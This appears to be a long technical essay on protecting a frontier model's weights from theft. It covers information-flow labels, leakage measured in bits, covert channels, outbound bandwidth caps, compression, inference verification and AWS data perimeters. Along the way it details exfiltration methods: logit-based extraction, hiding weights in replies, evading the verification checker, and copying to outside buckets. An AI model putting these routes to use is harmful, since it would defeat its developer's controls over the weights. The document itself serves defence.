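Declassification is the authorized lowering of a label. *Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, sorts the rules that researchers had proposed for it by what information a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. For example, the company might allow the relay program to release model A's accuracy score as a single percentage, at the evaluation team's request, once the test has finished.

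A rule that leaves out one of these can fail. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may log up to four digits of a customer's card number. If an attacker can choose which four, he can collect the whole number over several purchases. Similarly, if the company allowed each job to release one four-byte score, a dishonest researcher could define the score differently each time and collect a new piece of the weights.

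Sabelfeld and Sands specify what a program may release by grouping secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart. A program that may reveal only whether a number is odd or even must produce the same output for 4 as for 10. Similarly, if it may reveal only model A's accuracy, it must produce the same output for any two checkpoints with equal accuracy.

This approach ignores how hard a calculation is. Under one such definition, permission to publish an encrypted secret can also permit publishing the secret itself, because each encrypted version corresponds to exactly one original. So if the company sends encrypted backups of model A to an outside service, its rule should also specify which program encrypts them and who holds the key.

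How fast a program leaks a secret also matters. A program that only reports whether a guess is correct can eventually reveal the whole secret, but far more slowly than a program that prints it. A 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible values, so finding one weight this way would take about 33,000 guesses on average.

### Keeping attackers from influencing a release

Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, call declassification robust if an attacker who interferes with the system learns no more than one who only watches it. In their example, a program publishes a secret z if a variable x is true. An attacker who can change x controls whether the program publishes anything, and one who can copy a different secret into z controls what it publishes.

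The relay that posts loss values to the dashboard fails this test. The researcher's job supplies the number, so a tampered package in the job could set it. Limits on the number's range and on how often the relay posts keep the leak small, but they don't make the release robust. The release would be robust only if a trusted program calculated the number itself, using an evaluation and a schedule that the researcher couldn't change.

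Myers and colleagues accept that this is too strict for many useful systems, so they allow "endorsement", in which a program explicitly treats untrusted data as trusted. On the cluster, a security engineer could review an evaluation script and endorse it, and the relay would then accept scores only from that exact version.

### Measuring a release in bits

Quantitative information flow measures how much a release reveals. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, summarises the idea as:

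> initial uncertainty = information leaked + remaining uncertainty

Model A's weights take up 8 trillion bits, which is the most uncertainty an outsider could have about them. If a program always gives the same output for the same secret, the number of bits one run can leak is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a password check, which has two possible outputs and so can leak at most one bit. For a random 64-bit password, the check leaks far less on average, because a guess is almost always wrong.

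To apply this to larger releases, suppose model A has 100 layers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Suppose also that its width is 20,000, which means each layer passes on 20,000 numbers for each token. This is consistent with about 500 billion parameters. Logits are the scores the model gives every token in its vocabulary when it chooses the next one, and activations are the numbers its layers calculate along the way. At 16 bits per logit or activation, the limits are:

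| Release | Size | Most it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One accuracy score | 32 bits | 4 trillionths of the weights |
| Logits for 20,000 token positions | 4 GB | 0.4 percent of the weights |
| One set of activations per layer for a million tokens | 4 TB | All the weights |

The accuracy score is safe even if a malicious job chooses all 32 bits. If the test has 1,000 questions and the relay accepts only a whole number of correct answers, there are 1,001 possible scores, so each score can leak just under 10 bits.

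Logits need more care because they can reveal some of a model's weights. The final layer turns the model's internal numbers into logits, so large sets of logits follow a pattern that depends on that layer's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used logits to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, apart from a mathematical transformation they couldn't determine. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. Model A's final layer would have about 2 billion weights, or 0.4 percent of the total, so a thief couldn't run the model with that layer alone. The label (Internal, {A}) would suit modest sets of logits, because it limits them to people cleared for model A without treating each file as a checkpoint.

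An activation dump can be larger than the checkpoint, so its size doesn't usefully limit how much it can reveal about the weights. A full dump also records each layer's inputs and outputs, and with enough of them an attacker could solve for many of the weights. Large dumps should therefore keep the label (Weights, {A}).

#### Why averages can mislead

Smith showed that the average number of bits leaked can be a poor measure of danger. For example, a program that reveals a random 64-bit secret if the secret is divisible by 8, and otherwise outputs 1, leaks about 8.2 bits on average. That is slightly less than a program that always reveals the last nine bits. But the first program reveals the whole secret one time in eight, while an attacker who sees the second program's output has one chance in 2^55 of guessing the rest.

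Smith proposed measuring the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try and converting it into bits. By this measure, called min-entropy leakage, the first program leaks about 61 bits and the second leaks nine. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) cites a theorem that the largest possible min-entropy leak also limits the leak under other measures, whatever the attacker wants to learn. *Beyond Epsilon* (2026), a paper on data privacy, still relies on an equivalent limit.

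The company should limit the largest release a program can make, not the average, because a program that exported one copy of model A and nothing else all year would average less than 3 GB a day.

The number of bits also doesn't measure usefulness. A 4-bit copy of model A has only a quarter as many bits as the original but most of its abilities. The key to an encrypted checkpoint might be only 32 bytes long, but someone who already has the encrypted file can use the key to recover the weights. Keys should therefore have the checkpoint's label, regardless of their size.

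### Labels for files made from the weights

The labels below assume that a trusted program has confirmed what each file contains. Without that check, a file written by a job that read the weights should keep the label (Weights, {A}), because the job could have copied weight data into it.

| Derived file | What it reveals about model A | Proposed label |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised (lower-precision) copy | Most of its abilities | (Weights, {A}) |
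| Adapter, stored separately | Layer sizes and the effects of fine-tuning | (Internal, {A}) |
| Difference between base and fine-tuned weights | Either checkpoint, to someone who has the other | (Weights, {A}) |
| Merged model, averaged from A and B | Abilities of both, and A's weights to someone who has B | (Weights, {A, B}) |
| Optimiser state | Recent changes to every weight, and often the weights themselves | (Weights, {A}) |
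| Gradients | How training would change each weight | (Weights, {A}) |
| Distilled model | Some of its abilities, but not its weights | (Weights, {A-small}) |
| Numerical logs | Speed, error rates and loss values | (Internal, ∅) |
| Crash dumps and free-text logs | Possibly the weights themselves | (Weights, {A}) |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning produces while the original weights stay fixed. In the common LoRA method, the change to each weight matrix is the product of two much thinner matrices. With a typical thickness ("rank") of 16, the adapter for a 20,000-by-20,000 matrix would have 640,000 weights instead of 400 million. An adapter is of little use without the original model, so it can have a lower label than the model unless its training data was also secret. Many systems add the adapter into the original weights before running the model, which produces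 a full checkpoint that needs a checkpoint's label.

Simple arithmetic may recover the original model A from a weight difference or a merged model, even though neither can be run as A on its own. If the company publishes a fine-tuned version of A, anyone with the difference can subtract it from the published weights to get A's weights. Someone who has model B and knows the proportions of a merge of A and B can remove B's share and recover A, so the merged model needs both models' categories.

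Optimiser state usually shares a file with a 32-bit copy of the weights. Somebody could separate the two and give the optimiser state a lower label, but few people outside the training team need it, so the benefit would be small.

An attacker with an early checkpoint, the training settings and every later gradient could repeat the updates and arrive at the final weights. Carlini and colleagues describe earlier research that recovered a nearly exact copy of a small two-layer network from its gradients, but they say the known methods of this kind don't scale to production language models, which are much larger and have more complicated parts. Their assessment dates from 2024 and is weak evidence for relaxing the label on gradients. However, the overall size of a gradient is a single number and can go to the dashboard like a loss value.

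Logs need two labels because programs write very different things to them. The relay can check a table of numbers, but a crash dump is a copy of a program's memory, which may include the weights, and nobody can check a terabyte of it by eye.

### A small model trained on a large one's answers

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger one. Suppose the company uses model A's answers to train a student with 20 billion parameters, which takes up 40 GB. The high-water mark would label the student (Weights, {A}), even though nobody could reconstruct model A from it, because it holds at most 4 percent as many bits.

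Carlini and colleagues distinguish between stealing a model to get a copy that performs as well on certain tasks and stealing it to get one that gives nearly the same output for every input. If the company wants to prevent only the second kind of theft, the student can have a low label. If it also wants to keep model A's abilities from competitors or criminals, the student might be almost as sensitive as model A in the areas it was trained on.

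The better choice is to give the student its own category, such as (Weights, {A-small}). Engineers working on the student then wouldn't need clearance for model A, and the student would still have a checkpoint's protection. The company could lower the student's level after testing what it can do. If customers can already buy enough of model A's answers to train a similar student, a strict label on this one achieves less.

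The company must also be sure that the file contains a student model, because a dishonest researcher could split model A's checkpoint across 25 such files and copy out all of it. A trusted program should therefore run the training and save the result without letting the researcher's code write to the file.

### Files that reveal more together

Anderson and colleagues illustrate aggregation with satellite photographs. A government might safely release any one of them, but the whole collection would reveal what its satellites can see and where its intelligence agencies have been looking.

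Logits behave the same way. Carlini and colleagues could identify the width of a Pythia model, which was 2,048, from slightly more than 2,048 sets of logits, but not from fewer. A reviewer who looked at each set separately would have no reason to block its release.

Fine-tuned checkpoints can also reveal more in combination. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, started with several models whose makers had fine-tuned the same base and added the adapters into its weights. Each weight matrix was then:

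> W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ

W is the base matrix, which all the models share, and Mᵢ is the change from one adapter. Horwitz and colleagues alternately estimated the changes and the shared matrix until the estimates converged. They recovered the original weights of image models and of the language model Mistral-7B with very small errors. Mistral-7B took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop GPUs.

The method needs several versions with small changes of this kind, and in 2024 Horwitz and colleagues knew of no major model family released that way. But the company would face this risk if it published several specialised versions of model A, all with safety training, and kept the original secret. A later release could then reveal the original weights even if the first did not.

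A label on each file can't record how much information about the weights has already been released. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) derives limits on the total leakage from several outputs that depend on the same secret. The simplest limit is the sum of the maximum number of bits in each release. The company should keep this total for each model, across all users and for as long as the weights remain secret. If it kept a separate total for each person, colleagues could combine what they had each been allowed to release.

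For example, capping total logits at 1 GB, a quarter of the size of model A's final layer, would protect most of that layer but might still reveal the model's width. A running total wouldn't catch the problem with fine-tuned versions, because each is already as large as the original. Someone would have to compare each new release with all the earlier ones.

### Who approves a lower label

A human reviewer can consider the purpose of a release, which helps with unusual requests, but can't see what a program has hidden in a plot or a model file. Anderson and colleagues point out that even with Purple Penelope's confirmation step, a clever malicious program could attach secrets to something the user wanted to release. Reviewers who approve dozens of harmless files a day may also stop looking closely, and a dishonest reviewer can release anything.

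A fixed rule is quick and consistent. It might accept only a table with certain columns and a plausible range for each number. It fails when somebody uses the permitted format for other data, as with the card digits, or when each release is acceptable alone but the releases together are not. Research changes often, so people will also keep asking for exceptions, and each exception gives an attacker more ways to get data out.

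A size limit works even if the approver can't understand the file, and a tampered package can't bypass it with misleading content. But it doesn't protect short secrets such as keys, and it blocks legitimate large releases, such as publishing the student model.

Labels are useful for protecting weights because they can force every release through a program that only has to count bytes. Anderson and colleagues argue that labels add little because the programs trusted to lower them often have to solve the hardest part of the problem, but this is too pessimistic for weights. The company could automatically approve scores and plots that meet a fixed rule and keep the total size of releases within a limit. Any release that exceeds the limit would need approval from two people who hadn't requested it, a trusted program to produce the file, and a record of everything already released from the same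 model.

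## Covert channels and limits on outbound bandwidth

A program that counts bytes can limit only the data that passes through it. The researcher's job may also signal to other programs through file locks, disk activity or anything else they share. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program so that it can't pass information to anyone except its caller. He thought a system could have surprisingly many possible leaks, and that the remedy was to list and block them all. He doubted that any rigorous method would find every leak in even a moderately complex system.

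Lampson also described "legitimate" channels, the outputs people expect from a program. His example was the bill for using it, since a dishonest program could hide a message in the amount. Model A's replies to customers are also a legitimate channel, and they can carry far more data than a bill.

### Storage and timing channels

In a storage channel, one program changes something that another program can check. Lampson's example uses file locks, which on some systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. Suppose the researcher's job, at (Weights, {A}), opens a file in the scratch directory for reading, as the Bell–LaPadula rules permit. An Internal program then gets an error if it tries to write to the file. By opening the file or leaving it closed, the job can send one bit at a time without writing anything.

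Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, defines a timing channel as one that carries information by when something happens rather than what happens. In Lampson's example, a program varies how much it computes and how much it uses the disk. Another program on the same machine can detect the changes because its own work speeds up or slows down.

### Finding the channels

In 1983, the computer scientist Richard Kemmerer published a method for finding such channels, called the shared resource matrix. The analyst makes a table with a row for each attribute of a shared resource and a column for each operation that programs can request. Each cell records whether the operation can change the attribute, reveal it or do both. A small part of the matrix for the cluster might look like this:

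| Shared attribute | Read a file | Write to a file |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the file | Reveals | Changes |
| Whether the file is in use | Changes and reveals | Changes and reveals |
| Free disk space | No effect | Changes and reveals |

Writing to the disk reveals free space because the write fails when the disk is full. The analyst looks for attributes that a high-label process can change and a lower-label process can detect. Labels already protect the file's contents, but the attributes in the other two rows are possible channels. The analyst also looks for indirect paths. For example, if a public status page shows the free space, anyone who can load the page can receive the signal.

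The next step is to check whether two programs could use each channel and, if so, how fast they could send data through it. The programs need some way to coordinate, and the receiver of a timing signal needs a clock.

The method can find a channel only if the analyst has listed the attribute that the channel uses. For a GPU cluster, the list would have to include network congestion and the load on shared storage, and engineers would have to revise it whenever drivers or scheduling software changed.

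The Orange Book set its requirements by speed. It called channels above 100 bits per second "high" bandwidth, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, summarise the rules for each class:

- **B1:** no restrictions on covert channels.
- **B2:** the developer looks for storage channels and measures them. The design must avoid any above one bit per second, and the system must be able to log the use of any above a tenth of a bit per second.
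- **B3:** the same rules also cover timing channels.
- **A1:** the developer must use formal methods to search for channels, although Proctor and Neumann say that these tend to miss timing channels.

### Fuzzy time and the NRL Pump

Virtual machines on the VAX security kernel shared processors and disks. To make timing signals harder to read, the kernel's developers introduced "fuzzy time". The kernel delivered clock ticks at random intervals and randomly shifted when a program learned that a disk or network operation had finished. Without the second measure, a program could have used those operations as a substitute clock.

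Fuzzy time slowed input and output and deprived legitimate programs of accurate clocks. It also left slower channels open, because a receiver can average out the noise over time. Engineers on a GPU cluster need precise timings to find out why a training job is slow, so fuzzy time would probably be too disruptive on research machines. It might be acceptable on a server that only runs model A.

The US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) designed its Pump in the 1990s for messages that travel from a lower security level to a higher one. The sender needs acknowledgements, but a malicious receiver could send secrets down by varying how quickly it acknowledges each message. The Pump sits between the two systems and stores each message. It sends the acknowledgement itself after a random delay, with an average based on how fast the receiver has recently been accepting messages.

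This average stops the sender from filling the Pump's memory, but it still lets the receiver slightly influence what the sender sees. The Pump therefore reduces the channel without closing it, and it adds some delay and an extra device that the company must trust. A one-way link removes the channel by sending no acknowledgements, so the sender can't tell whether a message arrived.

### When a slow channel is still too fast

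Proctor and Neumann thought the Orange Book was too tolerant of covert channels. Adding delay or noise to a channel slows a leak but doesn't stop it. In one of their examples, a channel so noisy that it carries only a millionth of a bit of useful information per second could still reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question in about twelve days. In another example, a channel delivers one bit about every 17 minutes, and a quarter of the bits are wrong. By repeating the answer, a malicious program could make the receiver 99 percent sure of it in around five hours.

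They accepted slow channels in some situations, such as a system in system-high mode, whose users already have clearance for all the data, or a battlefield system whose secrets expire before they can leak. A company could also accept a slow channel if it could show that stealing the data this way would cost more than the data was worth.

For everything else, Proctor and Neumann wanted designers to give each level its own processors and let only specially built disk drives and network interfaces handle more than one level. They admitted that some ways of avoiding covert channels waste capacity. The waste would matter to an AI company, because a GPU reserved for one label sits idle whenever that label has no work. But a cluster on which everyone has clearance for model A avoids most of the problem, since only channels that lead out of the cluster matter.

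### How size changes the problem

Model A's checkpoint is 8 × 10^12 bits, so a covert channel fast enough to leak a military plan may be too slow to copy the weights.

| Speed of the channel | 1 TB checkpoint | 4-bit copy (250 GB) | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 250,000 years | 63,000 years | 4 minutes |
| 100 bits per second | 2,500 years | 630 years | 3 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | Under a thousandth of a second |
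| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | Under a millionth of a second |

Even a channel a hundred times faster than the Orange Book's limit for B2 would take 2,500 years to carry the checkpoint. For the weights, at least, the company can therefore ignore most of the channels that worried the designers of military systems and concentrate on fast ones. It does need to consider the channels' combined rate, however. If 10,000 servers each leaked a different part of the checkpoint at 100 bits per second, the total would be a megabit per second and the theft would take 93 days.

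The last column is a serious exception. A thief who already has an encrypted backup of model A from an outside provider needs only the key, and even the slowest channel in the table can leak it in minutes. The company should therefore use a separate key for outside backups and keep it off every machine that runs research jobs or serves the model.

Model weights are so large that a cap on total outgoing data can protect them even from an attacker who controls the servers. As Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over its network. Anthropic announced such limits in 2025, and the draft SL5 standard would enforce a cap in hardware.

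A cap works especially well on a research cluster, which needs to send out little besides scores, plots and reports. At 1 GB a day, copying out model A's checkpoint would take 1,000 days. Like the firewall, the device that enforces the cap must be outside the servers it limits.

### The replies of a serving system

A serving system's outbound bandwidth is harder to limit because customers pay for its output. With model A's vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry nearly 17 bits, or about 2 bytes. The replies could carry a terabyte in about six days at a million tokens per second, or in about 580 days at ten thousand tokens per second.

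These are the shortest possible times, achieved only if a compromised serving program replaces every reply with pieces of the weights and the thief receives them all. Customers would immediately complain about the missing replies, so a careful thief would use only part of the traffic and take longer.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how long that would take. They assume that the thief has taken over the server, must hide the data in normal-looking replies and collects it through customer accounts. Their formula is:

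> days = (bits in the model × fraction left after compression) ÷ (bits per account per day × accounts × share of bits the thief can use)

They allow the thief up to 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 percent of an assumed 100 million daily users, and up to a tenth of the bits each account receives. With those upper limits, the formula gives these times for model A:

| What each account receives per day | Full checkpoint | Checkpoint compressed 32 times |
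|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 4.6 years | 52 days |
| The same, plus one image | 33 days | 1 day |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 40 hours | 74 minutes |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 62 minutes | 2 minutes |

Brown and colleagues also assume that the company has a 0.1 percent chance of discovering the theft each day. For the text-only service, the thief would then have a 19 percent chance of getting the full checkpoint out undetected and a 95 percent chance of getting the compressed one out. The daily figure is a guess, and they acknowledge that sending more data might make discovery more likely, so the times in the table are more useful than these probabilities.

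Brown and colleagues propose keeping the servers that hold the language model's weights separate from those that produce the final speech or video. The connection between them then needs to carry only text, which takes much less bandwidth than video, so the company can set a much lower limit on it.

### Compressing the weights

The table's last column depends on how far a thief can compress a model without ruining it. Companies often serve models at 4 bits per weight. They rarely go much lower because the compressed model has to run quickly and well, but a thief needs to rebuild the model only once and can train it further afterwards. Brown and colleagues compressed two small open models from the Qwen2 family, retrained them and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25 percent.

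| Bits per weight | Qwen2-1.5B score | Bits per weight | Qwen2-7B score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 56.5 | 16 (original) | 70.5 |
| 2.03 | 55.5 | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| 1.15 | 54.9 | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| 0.58 | 48.4 | 1.5 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, about a fourteenth of its original size. At that ratio, model A would take up 72 GB. The larger model lost 22 points at 1.5 bits. It was retrained on only 50 million tokens, compared with a billion for the smaller one, which may explain some of the difference.

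Brown and colleagues suggest that very large models may be easier to compress, perhaps by a factor of 160 for Llama-3-70B. They base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and they didn't test whether the compressed model could still answer questions. The 32-fold compression in the table comes to half a bit per weight, which is lower than anything they tested on the Qwen2 models. A company should plan for a thief compressing a checkpoint to well under 100 GB, but there is only weak evidence that a large model could be shrunk to a few gigabytes and keep its abilities.

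Researchers also tried to make models harder to steal. Training a model to resist compression increased the compressed size by only 3 to 10 percent. Another defence regularly rearranged the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. An attacker could easily undo this for a single layer, although rebuilding a whole model appeared much harder.

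The most successful measure was a watermark, a hidden pattern in a copy's weights that records where and when the company made the copy. It survived ordinary further training, but Brown and colleagues didn't test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark may help the company trace a stolen copy, but it doesn't prevent the theft.

### Compressing the replies

The company can also compress model A's replies, which lets it lower the cap without cutting off customers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues propose placing a less sensitive "gateway" model outside the protected servers. Model A's server sends compressed data to the gateway over the capped connection, and the gateway expands it into ordinary text for the customer.

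A language model can compress text well because it predicts each token from the ones before it, and a predictable token needs few bits. If both ends run the same model, the receiver can recover the exact text. On real chatbot conversations, a general 7-billion-parameter model reduced the text to 18 percent of its original size. Adding an adapter trained on the right topic reduced it to 9 percent, or about 1.5 bits per token. When software chose the adapter from the customer's question alone, the text was reduced to 10 percent.

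Customers usually want a good answer rather than particular wording, so the large model can also rewrite its answer more briefly before it is compressed. On competition mathematics problems, this reduced the data to between 3 and 4 percent of the original answer's size. Accuracy stayed about the same when Rinberg and colleagues picked the most compressible of several answers, but they didn't measure whether the shorter answers were as clear or as good for teaching.

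In their most extreme method, a small model drafts an answer and prepares ten yes-or-no questions about it, the large model answers them, and the small model revises its draft. Only the ten answers have to leave the protected server, because the large model can work out the questions by simulating the small one. If model A's replies average 500 tokens and it produces a million tokens per second, ten bits per reply would come to 20,000 bits per second, and at that rate the full checkpoint would take more than 12 years to leave.

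The test used two of Anthropic's Claude models, the small Haiku and the large Opus. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku couldn't, the method corrected 23 to 72 percent on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. However, Haiku did nearly as well on most benchmarks when it answered its own questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult exam, Haiku corrected 6.5 percent alone and 7.9 percent with Opus's answers. Opus could also see the correct solution when it answered, which it couldn't in normal use. The results are therefore weak evidence that ten bits can replace a large model's reply.

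Ordinary compression is closer to practical, but small numerical differences between machines can make the two copies of the model produce different outputs, which corrupts the rest of the text.

### Checking the replies

A cap on outbound bandwidth limits how much data leaves but not what the data contains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether outgoing replies came from the model.

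When a model generates text, it calculates a probability for each possible next token and uses a random number to choose one. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a second computer with the same model, prompt and seed should choose nearly all the same tokens. Text that a thief has altered to carry weights will differ from the second computer's output more often.

The system works in three steps:

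1. A server outside the model's own servers logs each question, reply and seed.
2. An isolated verification server picks replies at random and runs them through a trusted copy of the model. It can read a whole reply in one pass, which uses the hardware several times more efficiently than generating the text did.
3. The server scores how likely each token was, given the seed. Security staff investigate if too many are implausible.

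Honest runs don't match perfectly, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. In the experiments, about 2 percent of tokens had more than one plausible choice as a result. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in the choices that the checker accepts. Rinberg and colleagues calculated that, for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, those choices can carry less than 0.5 percent of the information the replies could otherwise carry. At 1,000 GB of traffic a day, stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

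The next table compares the measures for model A at a million tokens per second. At ten thousand tokens per second, each time in the table would be a hundred times longer.

| Measure | Bits per token a thief could use | Full checkpoint | Checkpoint at 1.15 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 6 days | 10 hours |
| Compressed replies, with a matching cap | 1.5 | 62 days | 4 days |
| Shortened and compressed replies, with a matching cap | 0.6 | 154 days | 11 days |
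| Verification | 0.08 | 3 years | 83 days |

Verification gives the longest times but depends on more assumptions. It assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the log or the verification server, or predict which replies the server will check. The calculation also leaves out side channels, such as the timing of each reply. The company could narrow the timing channel by having the gateway release text at fixed intervals, but this would slow the service.

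The experiments used 500 ordinary prompts on four models of at most 30 billion parameters. An attacker might find prompts that leave the model more plausible choices, and Rinberg and colleagues say nobody has yet measured how much this would help the attacker.

False alarms could also be a problem. The paper gives the rate as below 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. If the company checked a million tokens per second, the first rate would produce up to 10,000 false alarms a second and the second would produce 100. The company would have to look for patterns across many replies instead of investigating each flagged token.

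Verification also detects a theft without stopping it, unless the company holds each reply until it passes. A cap works even if nobody is watching. The two work best together, because the cap limits the damage if verification fails, and verification gives staff a chance to respond before the weights have left. If a theft takes years, the model may also be out of date by the time the thief has all of it.

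### Algorithmic insights

Bandwidth limits do little to protect the methods that produced model A. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines algorithmic insights as new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some are large, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. Others fit in a few sentences, and experts at RAND's workshop said that even some of the most important could leak through an overheard phone call.

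A 10-kilobyte description of model A's training method could leak in about 22 hours over a channel of one bit per second, a rate the Orange Book would have allowed. A 2-megabyte training program would take about six months at that rate, but less than two days at 100 bits per second. No useful cap on a research cluster's outbound bandwidth could be low enough to stop the description or the program from leaking, since the cluster has to send out reports that are larger than the description.

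A thief with model A's weights can run the model immediately, while a thief with its training method needs computing power, data and skilled engineers, but can use the method to build many later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect.

One recommendation is to divide the knowledge so that fewer people and machines have all of it. Labels can support this on computers. For example, the training code could have its own category, which a researcher who only tests model A wouldn't need. The researcher might still learn the method in conversation, so the company also has to decide who may discuss it with whom.

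## Cloud data perimeters against copying to outside accounts

A bandwidth cap limits how much data leaves the company's network, but a cloud provider can copy files between two customers' accounts without sending them through that network. Suppose the company keeps model A's checkpoint in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) storage bucket that the researcher's job is allowed to read. The researcher creates a second bucket in a personal AWS account and sets its bucket policy, which controls who may use the bucket, to allow uploads made with his work credentials. If his work permissions let him write to any bucket, he can then have AWS copy the checkpoint directly into his own.

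Limiting his work permissions to certain buckets isn't enough, because he could give the job his personal account's credentials and upload with those. AWS warns customers about both methods. Both put the data in an account the company doesn't control, as Ding's uploads did.

### Identities, resources and networks

A data perimeter is a set of organisation-wide rules that allow access only when a trusted identity uses a trusted resource from an expected network. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* defines trusted identities as the company's own users and roles (a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). Trusted resources are the buckets and other resources in the company's accounts. Expected networks are the company's data centres and its virtual private clouds (VPCs), the private networks it runs inside AWS. Each definition also includes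 AWS services acting for the company.

AWS's *Perimeter overview* writes the rule as a formula, in which ∧ means "and":

> access in the perimeter ⇒ trusted identity ∧ trusted resource ∧ expected network

All three conditions are necessary, but they aren't sufficient. The researcher's job still needs ordinary permission to read the checkpoint.

AWS lets a company group its accounts into an "organization", with one management account in charge. Four kinds of policy then affect an attempt to copy the weights:

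- **Service control policy (SCP):** limits what the company's own users and roles may do, on any resource.
- **Resource control policy (RCP):** limits what anyone may do to the company's resources.
- **VPC endpoint policy:** limits the requests that pass through an endpoint, a private connection from a VPC to a service such as storage.
- **Bucket policy:** grants or denies access to one bucket, as its owner chooses.

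The first three never grant access. They only restrict what bucket policies and users' own permissions would otherwise allow.

### One attempt to copy the checkpoint

The researcher's job runs in the company's VPC with company credentials. AWS allows the job to read the checkpoint because the identity, the bucket and the network all belong to the company. The job then sends a request to upload the weights to the outside bucket.

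The outside bucket's policy allows the upload, since the researcher wrote it. The company's resource control policy has no effect, because it covers only the company's own buckets. The service control policy does apply, because the job is using a company identity. Its main part might look like this, with `o-company` standing for the organization's ID:

```
"Effect": "Deny",
"Action": "*",
"Resource": "*",
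"Condition": {
  "StringNotEqualsIfExists": { "aws:ResourceOrgID": "o-company" }
}
```

AWS compares the ID of the organization that owns the outside bucket with the company's ID and refuses the upload because they differ. It also refuses if the bucket's account belongs to no organization, which is likely for a personal account.

If the researcher uses his personal account's credentials instead, the service control policy doesn't apply, because it restricts only company identities. The endpoint policy can still stop him. AWS's sample version allows a request only if both the identity and the resource belong to the company, and here neither does.

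This upload could get through if the endpoint policy required the identity and the resource to belong to the same organization without specifying which one. If the researcher's personal account were in an organization of its own, his credentials and his bucket would have the same organization ID and pass the test. *Perimeter overview* therefore tells customers to write their own organization ID into the policy.

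The next table adds two attempts to download the checkpoint from outside the company's network. It assumes that the company has set up all the perimeter rules correctly and that the bucket policy would allow access in every case.

| Attempt | Service control policy | Resource control policy | Endpoint policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job uploads weights to the outside bucket with company credentials | Blocks it | Doesn't apply | Blocks it |
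| The job uploads them with the personal account's credentials | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Blocks it |
| The personal account downloads the checkpoint over the internet | Doesn't apply | Blocks it | Doesn't apply |
| A thief at home downloads it with the researcher's company credentials | Blocks it | Blocks it | Doesn't apply |

In the last row, the identity and the bucket are both trusted, so only the rules about expected networks stop the thief.

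Only the endpoint policy blocks the upload with personal credentials, and it applies only to requests that go through the endpoint. According to AWS's *Perimeter implementation*, an endpoint handles requests only for its own region, a geographic area containing a group of AWS data centres. A request to a bucket in another region takes a different route and avoids the policy. Many researchers also use notebooks, which are interactive coding pages, and some of these can run on a network AWS owns instead of in the company's VPC. The company should therefore require notebooks to run in its VPC, and use a proxy or firewall to block every other route to the internet.

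It needs that firewall anyway, because the researcher could upload the weights to a different cloud provider. AWS would never receive that request, so it couldn't apply any of these policies.

### Mandatory rules without labels

Service and resource control policies are mandatory in the sense that ordinary account holders can't change or override them. A team that owns a bucket can write a bucket policy that gives everyone full access, but AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* explains that a restriction set higher in the organization still applies. The restriction binds even the root user, who otherwise has full control of an individual account. Endpoint policies are easier to change because administrators attach them to individual endpoints, so the company should allow only its security staff to change them.

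Exemptions also need protection. Amazon's *data perimeter policy examples* let a user or role reach outside resources if it has a certain tag, a short piece of text attached to the identity. An exempt role resembles a trusted subject in the Bell–LaPadula model, and anyone who can add the tag can exempt a role. The examples therefore restrict who may set these tags when a session starts.

Unlike a security label, a perimeter rule doesn't depend on what the job has read. AWS would block a job from sending a single loss value to the outside bucket, even if the job had never opened the checkpoint. But it would let a job copy the whole checkpoint into a company bucket that every employee can read, because both buckets are trusted. AWS calls these controls "coarse-grained" and says they don't replace detailed permissions.

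The company could draw a narrower boundary by putting the accounts that hold model A into their own organizational unit, a subgroup of the organization. A rule could then stop identities in that unit from writing to anything outside it. The unit would be much like the private cluster at (Weights, {A}).

For cloud storage, checking the bucket's account has an advantage over checking the data. An SELinux label is normally lost when someone uploads a file to an object store, but the bucket's account is known for every request. A researcher can't avoid the rule by renaming, compressing or encrypting the weights.

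### Google Cloud and Azure

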